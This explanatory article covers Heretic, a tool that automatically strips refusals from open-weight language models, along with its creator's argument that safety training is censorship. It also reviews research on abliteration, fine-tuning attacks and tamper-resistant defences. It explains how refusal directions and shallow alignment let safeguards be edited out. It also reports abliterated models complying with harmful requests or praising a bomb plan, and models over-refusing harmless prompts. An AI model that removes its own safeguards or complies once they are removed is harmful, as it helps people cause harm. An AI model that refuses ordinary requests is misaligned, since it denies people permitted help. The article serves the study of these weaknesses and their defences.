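# Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's Heretic and the debate over fragile open-weight model safeguards

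## Weidmann, Heretic and the view that safety training is censorship

Heretic is a free program that removes AI language models' trained tendency to refuse requests. It works on models whose weights, the numbers that make them work, are public. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, a software developer, released it in 2025. Removing refusals had been a job for specialists, but Heretic does it with almost no input from the user. Weidmann regarded those refusals as censorship, while the companies that train them into their models regard them as a guard against people who want help with weapons, fraud or abuse. The dispute is part of a wider argument about whether companies should publish capable models in a form that anyone can alter.

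### Weights, refusals and downloaded models

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text in reply. Its weights are the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 8.2 billion of them. During the main training run, the developer's computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 report by the American broadcaster NPR, compares the weights to knobs and dials in a machine.

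After that run, a model can continue text but has not been specifically trained to refuse requests. Developers therefore add safety training, a later stage that teaches the model, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. A refusal is a reply that declines to help, for instance by saying that the request is illegal. Testers measure a model's refusal rate by giving it a fixed set of harmful prompts and counting the share it declines. The training is imprecise. Michigan Public reports that some harmful requests get through, that users complain about models refusing innocent ones, and that a forbidden question written as a poem can get an answer.

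Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Anyone who has a model's weights can do it, for example to improve the model's answers to medical questions or to weaken its refusals. Abliteration also weakens refusals, but it edits the weights directly instead of retraining the model. It relies on a refusal direction, a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers.

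Both routes require the weights, which not every company releases. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are hosted models, so their weights stay on servers the company controls and users reach them over the internet. The company can record exchanges, put filters around the model, close accounts, or withdraw the model at short notice. Abliteration is hard to apply to such a system because outsiders have no access to its internals, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), The Irish Times' reprint of a Financial Times investigation. Clever prompts can still make hosted models misbehave, but they don't change the weights, and the company can respond.

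An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen or OpenAI's GPT-OSS. News reports often call these models "open-source", although a developer may publish the weights without the training data. Once downloaded, the model runs on the user's own computer without an internet connection, so the developer cannot monitor requests to it. The developer can remove the file from its own page, but it cannot delete the copies people already have, and they can alter those copies and pass them on.

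An altered model may even end up on a server again, though one run by someone other than the original developer. Featherless, a company that runs open-weight models for its customers, has a page called *Qwen3 8B heretic* for a version of Alibaba's model that Weidmann edited. The company running such a copy could monitor or withdraw its own service, but Alibaba could not do either.

### What Heretic does

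Weidmann did not invent abliteration. The *Heretic* project page on the code-sharing site GitHub, where Weidmann used the name p-e-w, credits a 2024 paper with the original method. A mid-2026 version of the page, reproduced by the software directory Ecosyste.ms, lists six earlier tools.

Weidmann automated abliteration. A person abliterating a model by hand has to judge what to edit and how heavily, then check that the model still makes sense. Heretic searches automatically for an edit that reduces refusals while keeping the model's behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original. The second condition matters because a clumsy edit can damage the model so that it agrees to everything but writes nonsense.

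Users don't need to understand any of this. Weidmann says the tool is open to "anyone who knows how to run a command-line program". Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such work once required a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory but can now be done on a laptop costing about $400. Financial Times reporters removed the safeguards from one of Meta's Llama models in under ten minutes.

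By the project's own count, Heretic cut refusals by Google's Gemma 3 12B from 97 to 3 on a set of 100 harmful test prompts. Other people can rerun the evaluation, which is built into the program, to check for a misreported number, but that wouldn't fix a weakness in the measure. The evaluation registers only whether the model declined, not whether its answer was correct or would have helped somebody with bad intentions. Weidmann conceded part of this, writing that automated benchmarks "never tell the whole story", but the praise from users that he then quoted is not a test either.

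Two versions of the same Gemma model that people had abliterated by hand also refused 3 of the 100 prompts. So the Gemma figure is evidence that a program can suppress refusals as well as skilled people can, with less effort and expertise. Featherless reports a smaller drop for Weidmann's edited Qwen3-8B, from 100 refusals to 45. That model still declines nearly half the prompts, so Gemma's drop from 97 refusals to 3 looks like one of the program's better results.

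### Weidmann's case for removing refusals

Weidmann gave several independent reasons for building Heretic. The most basic is that he considers safety training a form of censorship. Under the handle p-e-w, he describes the tool as removing "censorship (aka 'safety alignment')" and puts quotation marks around the word "harmful" when describing the test prompts. Whether a refusal counts as censorship is mostly a question of values, and no experiment can settle it. Someone who thinks of censorship as a state silencing a speaker would say that a company silences nobody by preventing its product from explaining bomb-making. Weidmann used the word more broadly, to cover limits that a developer builds into what a model will tell its user.

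The view that safety training is censorship includes the testable claim that models refuse requests that have little to do with danger, especially those involving political speech. Weidmann had some support for this claim from people with no stake in Heretic. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) examined how 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia answered questions about political figures. It classes refusals, error messages and canned denials as "hard censorship", and quietly omitting or playing down key facts as "soft censorship". The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms, measured refusals of requests for politically critical material in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). Models refused 14% of these requests when the target was a permissive jurisdiction and 34% when it was a restrictive one.

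That is decent evidence that refusals depend on politics as well as danger, but it supports the case for Heretic less than it might seem to. The Oversight Board ran its tests through commercial services from Google and Microsoft, so some of those refusals may come from filters around the model rather than its weights. Heretic's headline figure is based on harmful prompts, so it doesn't show whether the edited Gemma model writes more freely about a dictator. And a model that leaves out awkward facts without refusing would presumably keep doing so after an edit aimed at refusal.

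Ball and Hackemann, two researchers in Munich, take a position similar to Weidmann's. In LMU's *The other side of AI safety*, Ball warns that "safety mechanisms designed to prevent misuse can themselves be misused", since a method that reliably blocks dangerous content can also block legitimate information. Ball is warning about what a government or company could do with the technique, which does not imply that every use of it is censorship, as Weidmann's wording roughly does.

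He also told NPR that AI is an information processing and retrieval system akin to a search engine, and that criminal use is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". This argument rests partly on the familiar moral view that the person who misuses a tool is to blame for the misuse. The comparison with a search engine, however, is a factual claim. It holds if an edited model gives a would-be attacker nothing beyond what a search engine and a library already offer, but fails if the model gives more, by writing working code or by correcting a beginner's mistakes as they happen. Marginal risk is the term for the harm a release adds beyond what existing models, search engines and books already make possible.

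Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, pointed to a different gap in the analogy. The models' encouragement worried him more than the information they provide. He described to NPR the "bubbly persona" of some abliterated models, which, unlike a list of search results, praise a user's plan to build a bomb, and he imagined the effect on someone with no other company. He based this on watching the models at work and offered no measurement of how often such praise changes what a person does. Hunter and Schwartz both accept that models without refusals also have proper uses, such as simulating possible terrorist attacks for the police or supporting cybersecurity research.

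Weidmann's third complaint concerned who makes the rules. He told Michigan Public that a "very small set of entities", meaning the large AI companies, decides what is acceptable, and that the result is "a stifling intellectual climate". It is hard to dispute that a few companies set the rules for the most widely used models. Whether they should is a question about legitimate authority, which test results can do little to settle. His own answer was to let each user decide. On its website, the Heretic Project invites visitors to "take control of the most important technology of our time" and promises models that "always follow your instructions". This goes further than an objection to censorship, because someone could want models to discuss any political subject without wanting them to follow every instruction from every person.

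His last argument is that if the powerful have unrestricted models and nobody else does, that "will lock in power structure forever". Events could in principle support or refute this prediction, although the word "forever" makes the full claim untestable. Its premises are easier to examine. One is that governments and large companies use models without the restrictions that the public gets. Another is that removing refusals from open-weight models would close the gap, which the evidence only partly supports. According to Michigan Public's May 2026 summary of the International AI Safety Report, open-weight models were less than a year behind the most capable closed ones. Heretic can therefore remove refusals from a model that is some months behind, but it can't give anyone access to the most capable closed models.

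### From release to archive

Weidmann created Heretic's code repository on GitHub on 21 September 2025. The earliest Ecosyste.ms figures, from the end of that month, show one star, a bookmark GitHub users give to projects they like. A later entry shows 25,075. By May 2026 Weidmann had given the Financial Times a count of more than 3,500 edited models and 13 million downloads.

At about the same time, Weidmann posted a notice to supporters of the Heretic Project that began by declaring the project "under attack". He placed a Latin quotation above it, attributed to Giordano Bruno, the philosopher whom the Inquisition condemned for heresy in 1600. In it, Bruno tells his judges that they perhaps feel more fear in passing the sentence than he does in receiving it. Weidmann wrote that "authoritarian attitudes towards AI" were growing stronger around the world.

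Most of the notice deals with practical matters. The code, the edited models and the community's conversations depended mainly on American companies, and Weidmann wanted copies and alternatives elsewhere so that no single host could make the project disappear. The project already had a read-only copy of its code in Germany, and it later opened a second discussion channel. Weidmann was also the only maintainer with the right to change the code. He hoped to share that role eventually, but worried that doing so would lower quality and make security harder to manage. In July 2026 he warned that he would have to stop.

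Weidmann died in late November 2026.

The original repository became a read-only archive on 28 November 2026, so the code is still there but nobody can add to it. Other developers have continued the project. They didn't need permission because Weidmann had published Heretic under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it on the same terms. Umrethe's *heretic*, a successor repository, is intended not only to remove censorship but also to suppress "slop", the stock phrasing typical of machine-written text, and to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user. Models already edited with the original program do not depend on either repository.

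The dispute around Heretic is therefore about whether safeguards can survive changes to a model's weights and, if they cannot, whether developers should release the weights of capable models at all. Neither question depends on what happens to Heretic or its maintainer.

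## Why safety training can be undone by changing the weights

Heretic exploits a weakness that researchers had already found by other means. In 2023 a group led by Xiangyu Qi at Princeton University showed that a little further training could weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intended it. Much of the research since then has tried to explain why.

### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested two chat models, Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI kept GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights private but sold fine-tuning as a service, in which customers supplied examples and OpenAI changed the weights. Before and after fine-tuning, the researchers gave each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibited. GPT-4, a stronger model, rated every answer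 for harm from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

A single training pass through Alpaca, a widely used public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dolly, another ordinary collection, produced smaller rises. A company adapting such a model into a tutor for schoolchildren, the researchers' own example, could weaken its refusals without noticing. Mixing examples of refusals into Alpaca limited the damage, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate still rose to about 20%.

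Deliberate attempts to remove safeguards had a much larger effect. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. Developers, by comparison, use thousands or even millions of examples in safety training.

Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. The model might forget its earlier training, or training it to be more helpful might conflict with training it to refuse. They couldn't distinguish between these explanations from their experiment. They also tested only two models, both long out of date, and relied mostly on GPT-4's ratings.

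### The first few words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) later offered a more specific explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, arguing that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far, so the opening words strongly influence the rest. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the same 330 requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

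The researchers compared the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base versions, which had not gone through safety training. They fed both versions of each model the same harmful answers and measured how much their next-token predictions differed at each position. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted its continuation much as the base model did.

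They then started the base models' replies with the first words of a refusal. This cut base Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording, and base Gemma's from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A few words thus gave models with no safety training most of the reduction in harmful answers that such training provides. Conversely, when the chat models' replies already contained the start of a harmful answer, their rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%.

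This would explain why fine-tuning can undo safety training so quickly. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 on harmful examples, its predictions for the opening tokens changed the most. Six small updates to the weights raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

The usual training methods do little to teach a model anything deeper than opening with a refusal. Example answers written by people don't normally start explaining how to commit a crime and then switch to a refusal. Another common stage of training rewards or penalises the model's own replies, but if those replies always open with a refusal, this stage hardly ever penalises what the model would have written after a different opening.

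Later work suggests that this shallowness comes from the training method and that developers can reduce it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that had 2.7 times the effect of a standard method on unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens. It also made the models more resistant when someone else supplied the opening words of a response. But a model that resists this attack on the text could still lose its refusals if someone changes its weights.

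### A small share of the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights responsible for refusal. They estimated how much each weight in the 7-billion- and 13-billion-weight chat versions of Llama-2 mattered for refusing harmful requests and how much it mattered for following ordinary instructions. About 3% of the weights mattered only for refusal.

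With that 3% disabled, the model went from refusing every harmful prompt to refusing fewer than 10% of them. Its average accuracy on six general tests dropped from 58% but stayed above 50%. When the researchers instead disabled the weights that mattered most for refusal, regardless of what else those weights did, accuracy fell to about 35%, so some weights evidently contribute to both refusal and general ability.

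Wei and colleagues also tested whether freezing the weights most important for safety would protect refusal. They froze up to about two-thirds of the model and fine-tuned the rest on Alpaca. Freezing cut the share of harmful prompts that the model answered from 53% to 23% after fine-tuning on ten examples, but only from 94% to 89% after 100. The researchers suspected that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism. They tested only Llama-2 models, partly because few other open-weight models then had strong safety training, and counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as an answer.

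### One refusal direction or several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which Heretic's project page credits, approached the same problem through models' internal activity. As a model processes text, each stage of the calculation produces a long list of numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across that list. The paper compared the average activity on harmful requests with the average on harmless ones and found one direction in each model that largely controlled refusal.

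"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 13 open-weight chat models from five families, the largest with 72 billion weights. Erasing one direction in the models' internal activations sharply reduced refusals across 100 harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The effect of adding the direction suggests that it helps cause refusals rather than merely accompanying them.

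The results varied more on a second benchmark, which measured how often an edited model complied with a harmful request. With the developers' default instructions, the edited Qwen models complied with 78% to 84% of the prompts, but the edited Llama-2 models complied with only 4% to 23%. The Llama-2 figures were far higher without those instructions, so something besides the one direction was contributing to their refusals. Arditi and colleagues described their paper as an existence proof. They did not know what the direction represented, and they warned that the finding might not hold for larger or later models.

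Work since 2025 has disputed that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models by optimising for the effect on refusal instead of averaging activity. They found regions, which they call cones, in which every direction controls refusal. They also found independent directions, meaning that interfering with one does not disturb the other. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found a dominant refusal direction in Llama 3 8B, along with smaller ones for features such as role-play, which strengthen or weaken it.

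Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, accept part of both accounts. They used 11 sets of prompts that call for different kinds of refusal, including dangerous requests, requests too vague to answer and requests for things a language model cannot do. They found a different direction for each set. Most pairs of directions had a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of the 11 had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, with refusals of harmful and harmless requests rising together. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details.

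When Joad and colleagues erased the direction for dangerous requests, the models stopped refusing most of the safety prompts but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond their abilities. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that a single direction is enough to turn safety refusals on and off, while other refusals have a different structure. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise reports separate directions for "I don't know" and "I shouldn't", which change the reason a model gives for refusing.

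Much of the disagreement arises because describing refusal is a different task from switching it off. The 2025 papers make a good case that a full description needs several directions. But one direction has often been enough to switch off safety refusals, and that matters more for how fragile safeguards are. There may be exceptions among safety refusals. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) warns that defeating one component of refusal may leave another untouched, although its experiments cover only one Gemma model and two categories of request.

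Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared older and newer releases in five pairs of models, using 972 harmful prompts. Young found that the newer releases were not uniformly more resistant to editing, although newer safety training could in principle have spread refusal more widely within the model and made it harder to remove. The differences between individual pairs are uncertain because an automatic judge scored the refusals, the search for each edit was limited, and few runs were repeated.

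### Recognising harm and declining to help

Arditi and colleagues had left open whether their direction represented refusal or something like "danger". Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent the two separately. In the Llama and Qwen models they examined, internal activity at the end of the user's request grouped requests by whether they were harmful, while activity at the end of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later, grouped them by whether the model was going to refuse.

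To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions really differ, Zhao and colleagues gave the model harmless requests, each followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answered "No". Pushing its activity along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong, objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as refusing to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may be quite shallow, triggering the words that models use when they refuse.

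Their most relevant result for open-weight models is that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests left the internal signal that marked those requests as harmful largely unchanged. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that a similar signal grows clearer as a harmful reply continues, though it shows up well only when someone inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn.

Later studies have tried to reproduce the separation, with mixed results. *HARC* (2026) reports it in five model families, but only at certain stages of the calculation. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares four models. In two of them, refusal depended on recognising harm. In a third, it tracked moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth was unclear.

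The experiments described so far use very different methods, but they all support the inference that safety training teaches a model to refuse without removing what it knows. None of them tests this by cataloging a model's dangerous knowledge. The best argument for it is that the changes are too small to have added such knowledge. Abliteration adds no information about chemistry or computer code, so if the edited model answers a question about either correctly, the original must already have contained the means to do so. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could teach a model some new facts, but ten examples can't account for harmful answers across 11 kinds of prohibited use.

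### Compliance and competence

A model that has stopped refusing may still answer badly, even if it retains the relevant knowledge. Most of these studies, like Heretic's built-in evaluation, measure whether the model complies with a request, not how good its answer is.

The easiest way to measure compliance is to search each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and count the replies that contain one. Heretic does this when it searches for an edit to a model's weights. This method wrongly counts nonsense and evasive replies as compliance if they avoid the listed phrases. It can also count a full answer as a refusal because it includes an apology.

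Different scoring methods may partly explain why two of the older studies reported such different results after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca. Wei and colleagues counted an answer as compliant if it lacked refusal phrases, and found that the model complied with 94% of harmful prompts after training on only 100 examples. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the content, and it gave the worst rating to 16.1% of answers after one pass through the full dataset. The studies also used different prompts and training, so scoring may not explain the entire gap.

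Young compared phrase counting with an automatic judge, WildGuard, on the same replies from 42 edited models. Phrase counts from the start of each reply agreed with WildGuard on average, but for a typical model the two differed by 7 percentage points, in either direction. Counts over the whole reply found more refusals than WildGuard did, mainly because long answers often include warnings and disclaimers near the end. WildGuard also makes mistakes. Nobody checked the replies in this study by hand, but Young cites an earlier comparison with human labels in which phrase matching scored 0.37 and WildGuard 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

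Editing can also damage a model. Arditi and colleagues found little change on most tests of general ability, but scores consistently fell on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. They thought this made sense because its questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. In Young's main set of 42 edited models, the average change across five tests ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. An edited Gemma model outside that set lost 53 points on a programming test.

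General tests like these don't show how well an edited model can carry out a harmful task. Young found that a second automatic judge classed about 75% of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful, but a harmful answer may still be wrong. In one of the earlier experiments that Young reviews, an edit raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, edited coding models complied with requests to insert vulnerabilities into software, but their success rate depended on their size. Removing refusal gives a user access to whatever ability a model already has, so the same edit matters more as open-weight models improve.

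## Experiments with safeguards designed to survive tampering

Safety training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, so a developer who plans to publish the weights can try to make the refusals harder to remove or to keep the knowledge out of the model. Researchers have tested both approaches to increase tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard still works after someone deliberately changes the weights.

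### Training against a simulated attacker

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which simulates tampering attacks during training. The method starts from an ordinary safeguard. In the main experiments, this was training that pushed the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards random noise, so that it could no longer answer questions related to weapons. When this safeguard was used on its own, fine-tuning attacks brought accuracy on biosecurity questions back up from 27% to an average of 62%.

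TAR then adds a loop, which ran 750 times in these experiments:

1. The program copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker might. A step is one small update to the weights.
2. It measures how well the safeguard holds in the attacked copy, using hazardous text that the simulated attacker did not train on.
3. It works out which change to the original weights would have made the safeguard hold better, and which change would best preserve ordinary ability.
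4. It applies both changes to the original weights, discards the copy and starts again.

Formally, TAR looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\alpha \, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} S\big(A_k(\theta)\big) + \beta \, R(\theta)$$

Here $K$ is the number of simulated attacks, and $A_k(\theta)$ is the set of weights that attack $k$ produces when it starts from $\theta$. The tamper-resistance loss, $S$, is averaged over all the attacks and is low when the safeguard still works on hazardous text. The other loss, $R$, is low when the model predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity on that text stays close to what it was before the loop began. The developer sets the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which determine how much each term counts.

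Unlike in ordinary safety training, the first term scores the weights after an attack, while the program adjusts the weights from before it. Tracing exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of 64 further updates would take too much computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift. It calculates a correction for the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

The choice of $S$ mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues chose it to make the attacker's training error as high as possible, the error rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell again. They had more success training the model to be as uncertain as possible, after an attack, about what comes next in hazardous text.

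They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that measure weapons knowledge indirectly. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biosecurity safeguard and 24 on each of the others. Most attacks ran for 500 steps, and their data and settings varied. The table shows the percentage of questions the models answered correctly.

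| Subject | Original model | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attack | General knowledge, original and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

The best competing method in the biosecurity test ended at 61.3% after the attacks, so TAR did much better on the researchers' own test. However, TAR lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. Harmless fine-tuning still worked, and further training on economics raised economics scores by 5 points while restoring little of the hazardous knowledge.

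TAR did much less to protect refusal, the safeguard Heretic removes. After five fine-tuning attacks, adversarial prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary one. Before any attack, they succeeded more often against the TAR model, at 31.4% compared with 14.7%. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Small changes to the test

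Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise, mostly against attacks that the original papers reported the defences could withstand. In one experiment they repeated the same attacks five times, shuffling the training examples differently each time. The TAR paper had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third restored biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack passed 60%, close to the unprotected model's accuracy. RepNoise also failed in some runs. Switching to a more widely used training program, or slightly changing the settings, made the attacks more reliable.

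One failure required no change to the weights. The first public TAR model scored about 25% when researchers gave it the questions as plain text, but above 45% when they used Llama's normal chat format and read its full answers. The model had evidently kept more knowledge of biology than the plain-text test measured.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the protected models on material unrelated to the forbidden subject. After training on a hundred harmless examples, the RepNoise model largely went back to answering harmful questions. TAR's biosecurity score also largely recovered. Because the new material contained no dangerous information, the defences must have hidden the models' knowledge rather than deleted it.

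The loss of ability was also larger than it had appeared from one general-knowledge test. A corrected TAR model lost about 11 points on that test, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. It often answered even harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", with nonsense.

In a revised version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues accepted much of the criticism. They traced the chat-format problem to hazardous text accidentally included in the data meant to preserve ordinary ability. The problem disappeared when they cleaned the data and retrained the model, as Qi and colleagues confirmed. Tamirisa and colleagues also found a software fault that had limited their test attacks to orderings of the examples already used in training. After fixing it, like Qi and colleagues, they saw results vary between runs of 1,000 steps, but TAR consistently resisted attacks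 of 500 steps. In the revised paper, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps, down from up to 5,000 in the version that Qi and colleagues examined.

That correction is fair, but it leaves a much smaller claim. Someone able to run 500 steps of fine-tuning can usually run 1,000. *TamperTest*, a 2026 testing framework, tracks a model throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, which makes it easier to see when a safeguard fails.

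Single runs have continued to give misleading results. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared RepNoise with a newer defence, BECON, on a harmfulness score where lower is better. In one run RepNoise scored 15.7 and BECON 27.5, which made RepNoise look clearly better. In two more runs of the same attack, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON stayed near 25.

### Why the number of attempts matters

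The TAR paper's headline figures were averages over all the attacks. The version that Qi and colleagues examined included 28 attacks, and the two that clearly defeated the biosecurity safeguard barely changed the average. The average doesn't matter to an attacker, who needs only one attack to succeed.

If a single attempt has a 5% chance of defeating a safeguard, a researcher who tries it once will probably report that the safeguard held. But if attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40% after ten attempts and about 92% after 50 (1 − 0.95^50).

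Real attempts are rarely independent because they involve the same model and similar methods, so they tend to fail for the same reasons. In the extreme case, 5% of harmful requests get an answer every time and the other 95% never do, so 50 attempts get no more requests answered than one attempt does.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) report results between these extremes in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They edited the weights of a TAR-protected Llama model in many slightly different ways. One randomly chosen edit produced harmful answers to 13% of the prompts in one test set. With 20 edits, at least one produced a harmful answer for 52% of the prompts, compared with the 94% expected if each edit had succeeded or failed independently of the others.

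Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, who may learn from earlier ones. With a different defence, SEAM, a random edit succeeded on only 4% of the same prompts, but a single edit selected for its success on other prompts worked on 84%. The calculation also holds only if the attacker can recognise success. It is easy to tell whether a model has stopped refusing, but much harder to tell whether it has correctly answered a technical question the attacker doesn't understand.

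### The newest comparison of defences

Until recently, the inventors of each defence mostly tested it with attacks and measures they chose themselves. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences, to the same nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 variations and kept the most harmful result. They ignored results that lowered the model's score on a general test by more than a tenth, since an attacker gains little from a model that no longer works.

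No model withstood the attacks. Every model's worst result was above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests. TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12 from the unprotected model's. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the original. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 8 points of that loss, and wrong answers for the rest.

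Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood the full-strength attacks. Some helped against a much weaker attack. After the researchers tuned Booster for that attack, it cut Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could still be useful to a company that accidentally weakens a model's refusals while adapting it, though preventing such accidents is a more modest goal than stopping someone who wants to remove the refusals.

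Most of the models had at most 8 billion weights, though two larger models without defenses were about as easy to alter. The benchmark did not test data filtering, and its nine attacks did not include abliteration.

### Making refusal harder to edit out

Safeguards against fine-tuning protect only partly, at best, against direct edits of the weights. Kuo and colleagues applied abliteration to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on three sets of harmful prompts. The attack succeeded on 85% to 97% of prompts with the unprotected model and on 73% to 96% with SEAM, which is supposed to make a model lose its general abilities when someone fine-tunes it for harm. TAR resisted better, with attack success rates of 26% to 62%, although another analysis in the same paper reports rates as high as 77%. All these figures count a prompt as a success if any of up to 96 edited versions of the model answered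 it harmfully. They therefore describe a persistent attacker, and a single downloaded version would answer fewer of the prompts.

The result makes sense because TAR and SEAM train against simulated or expected fine-tuning, while abliteration changes the weights in another way. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for fine-tuning defences against edits that plant hidden behaviour in a model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that tamper resistance involves more than resistance to fine-tuning, since people who run a model themselves can more easily manipulate its prompts or internal activity.

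Several groups have therefore built defences against abliteration itself. One approach simulates the edit during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. In a review of this work, Young reports that one such method cut the success rate of attacks on the refusal direction from 53% to 10% on Llama-3-8B, and that another, which disrupts the direction at random during training, cut it by about 95%. Kuo and colleagues' version reduced the success of abliteration by 10% to 20%. Another method trains models to spread the refusal over more of the reply rather than concentrate it in the opening words. Abliteration then lowered the refusal rate by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary models.

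Other defences try to hide the refusal direction. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaced the activity that triggers refusal with random stand-ins and adjusted later parts of the model to compensate. Refusal after abliteration rose by about 2 points on Llama-3-8B. It rose by nearly 15 on Gemma-2-9B, but that model lost more ability and produced harmful output about as often as before. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes a way to add false signals to a trained model's weights without retraining, so that a program looking for the refusal direction finds the wrong one. Young reports that this reduced the success rate of a Heretic attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 88.7% to 18%. Young also describes a defence that allows refusals to be removed but makes the edited model give false answers to most hazardous questions.

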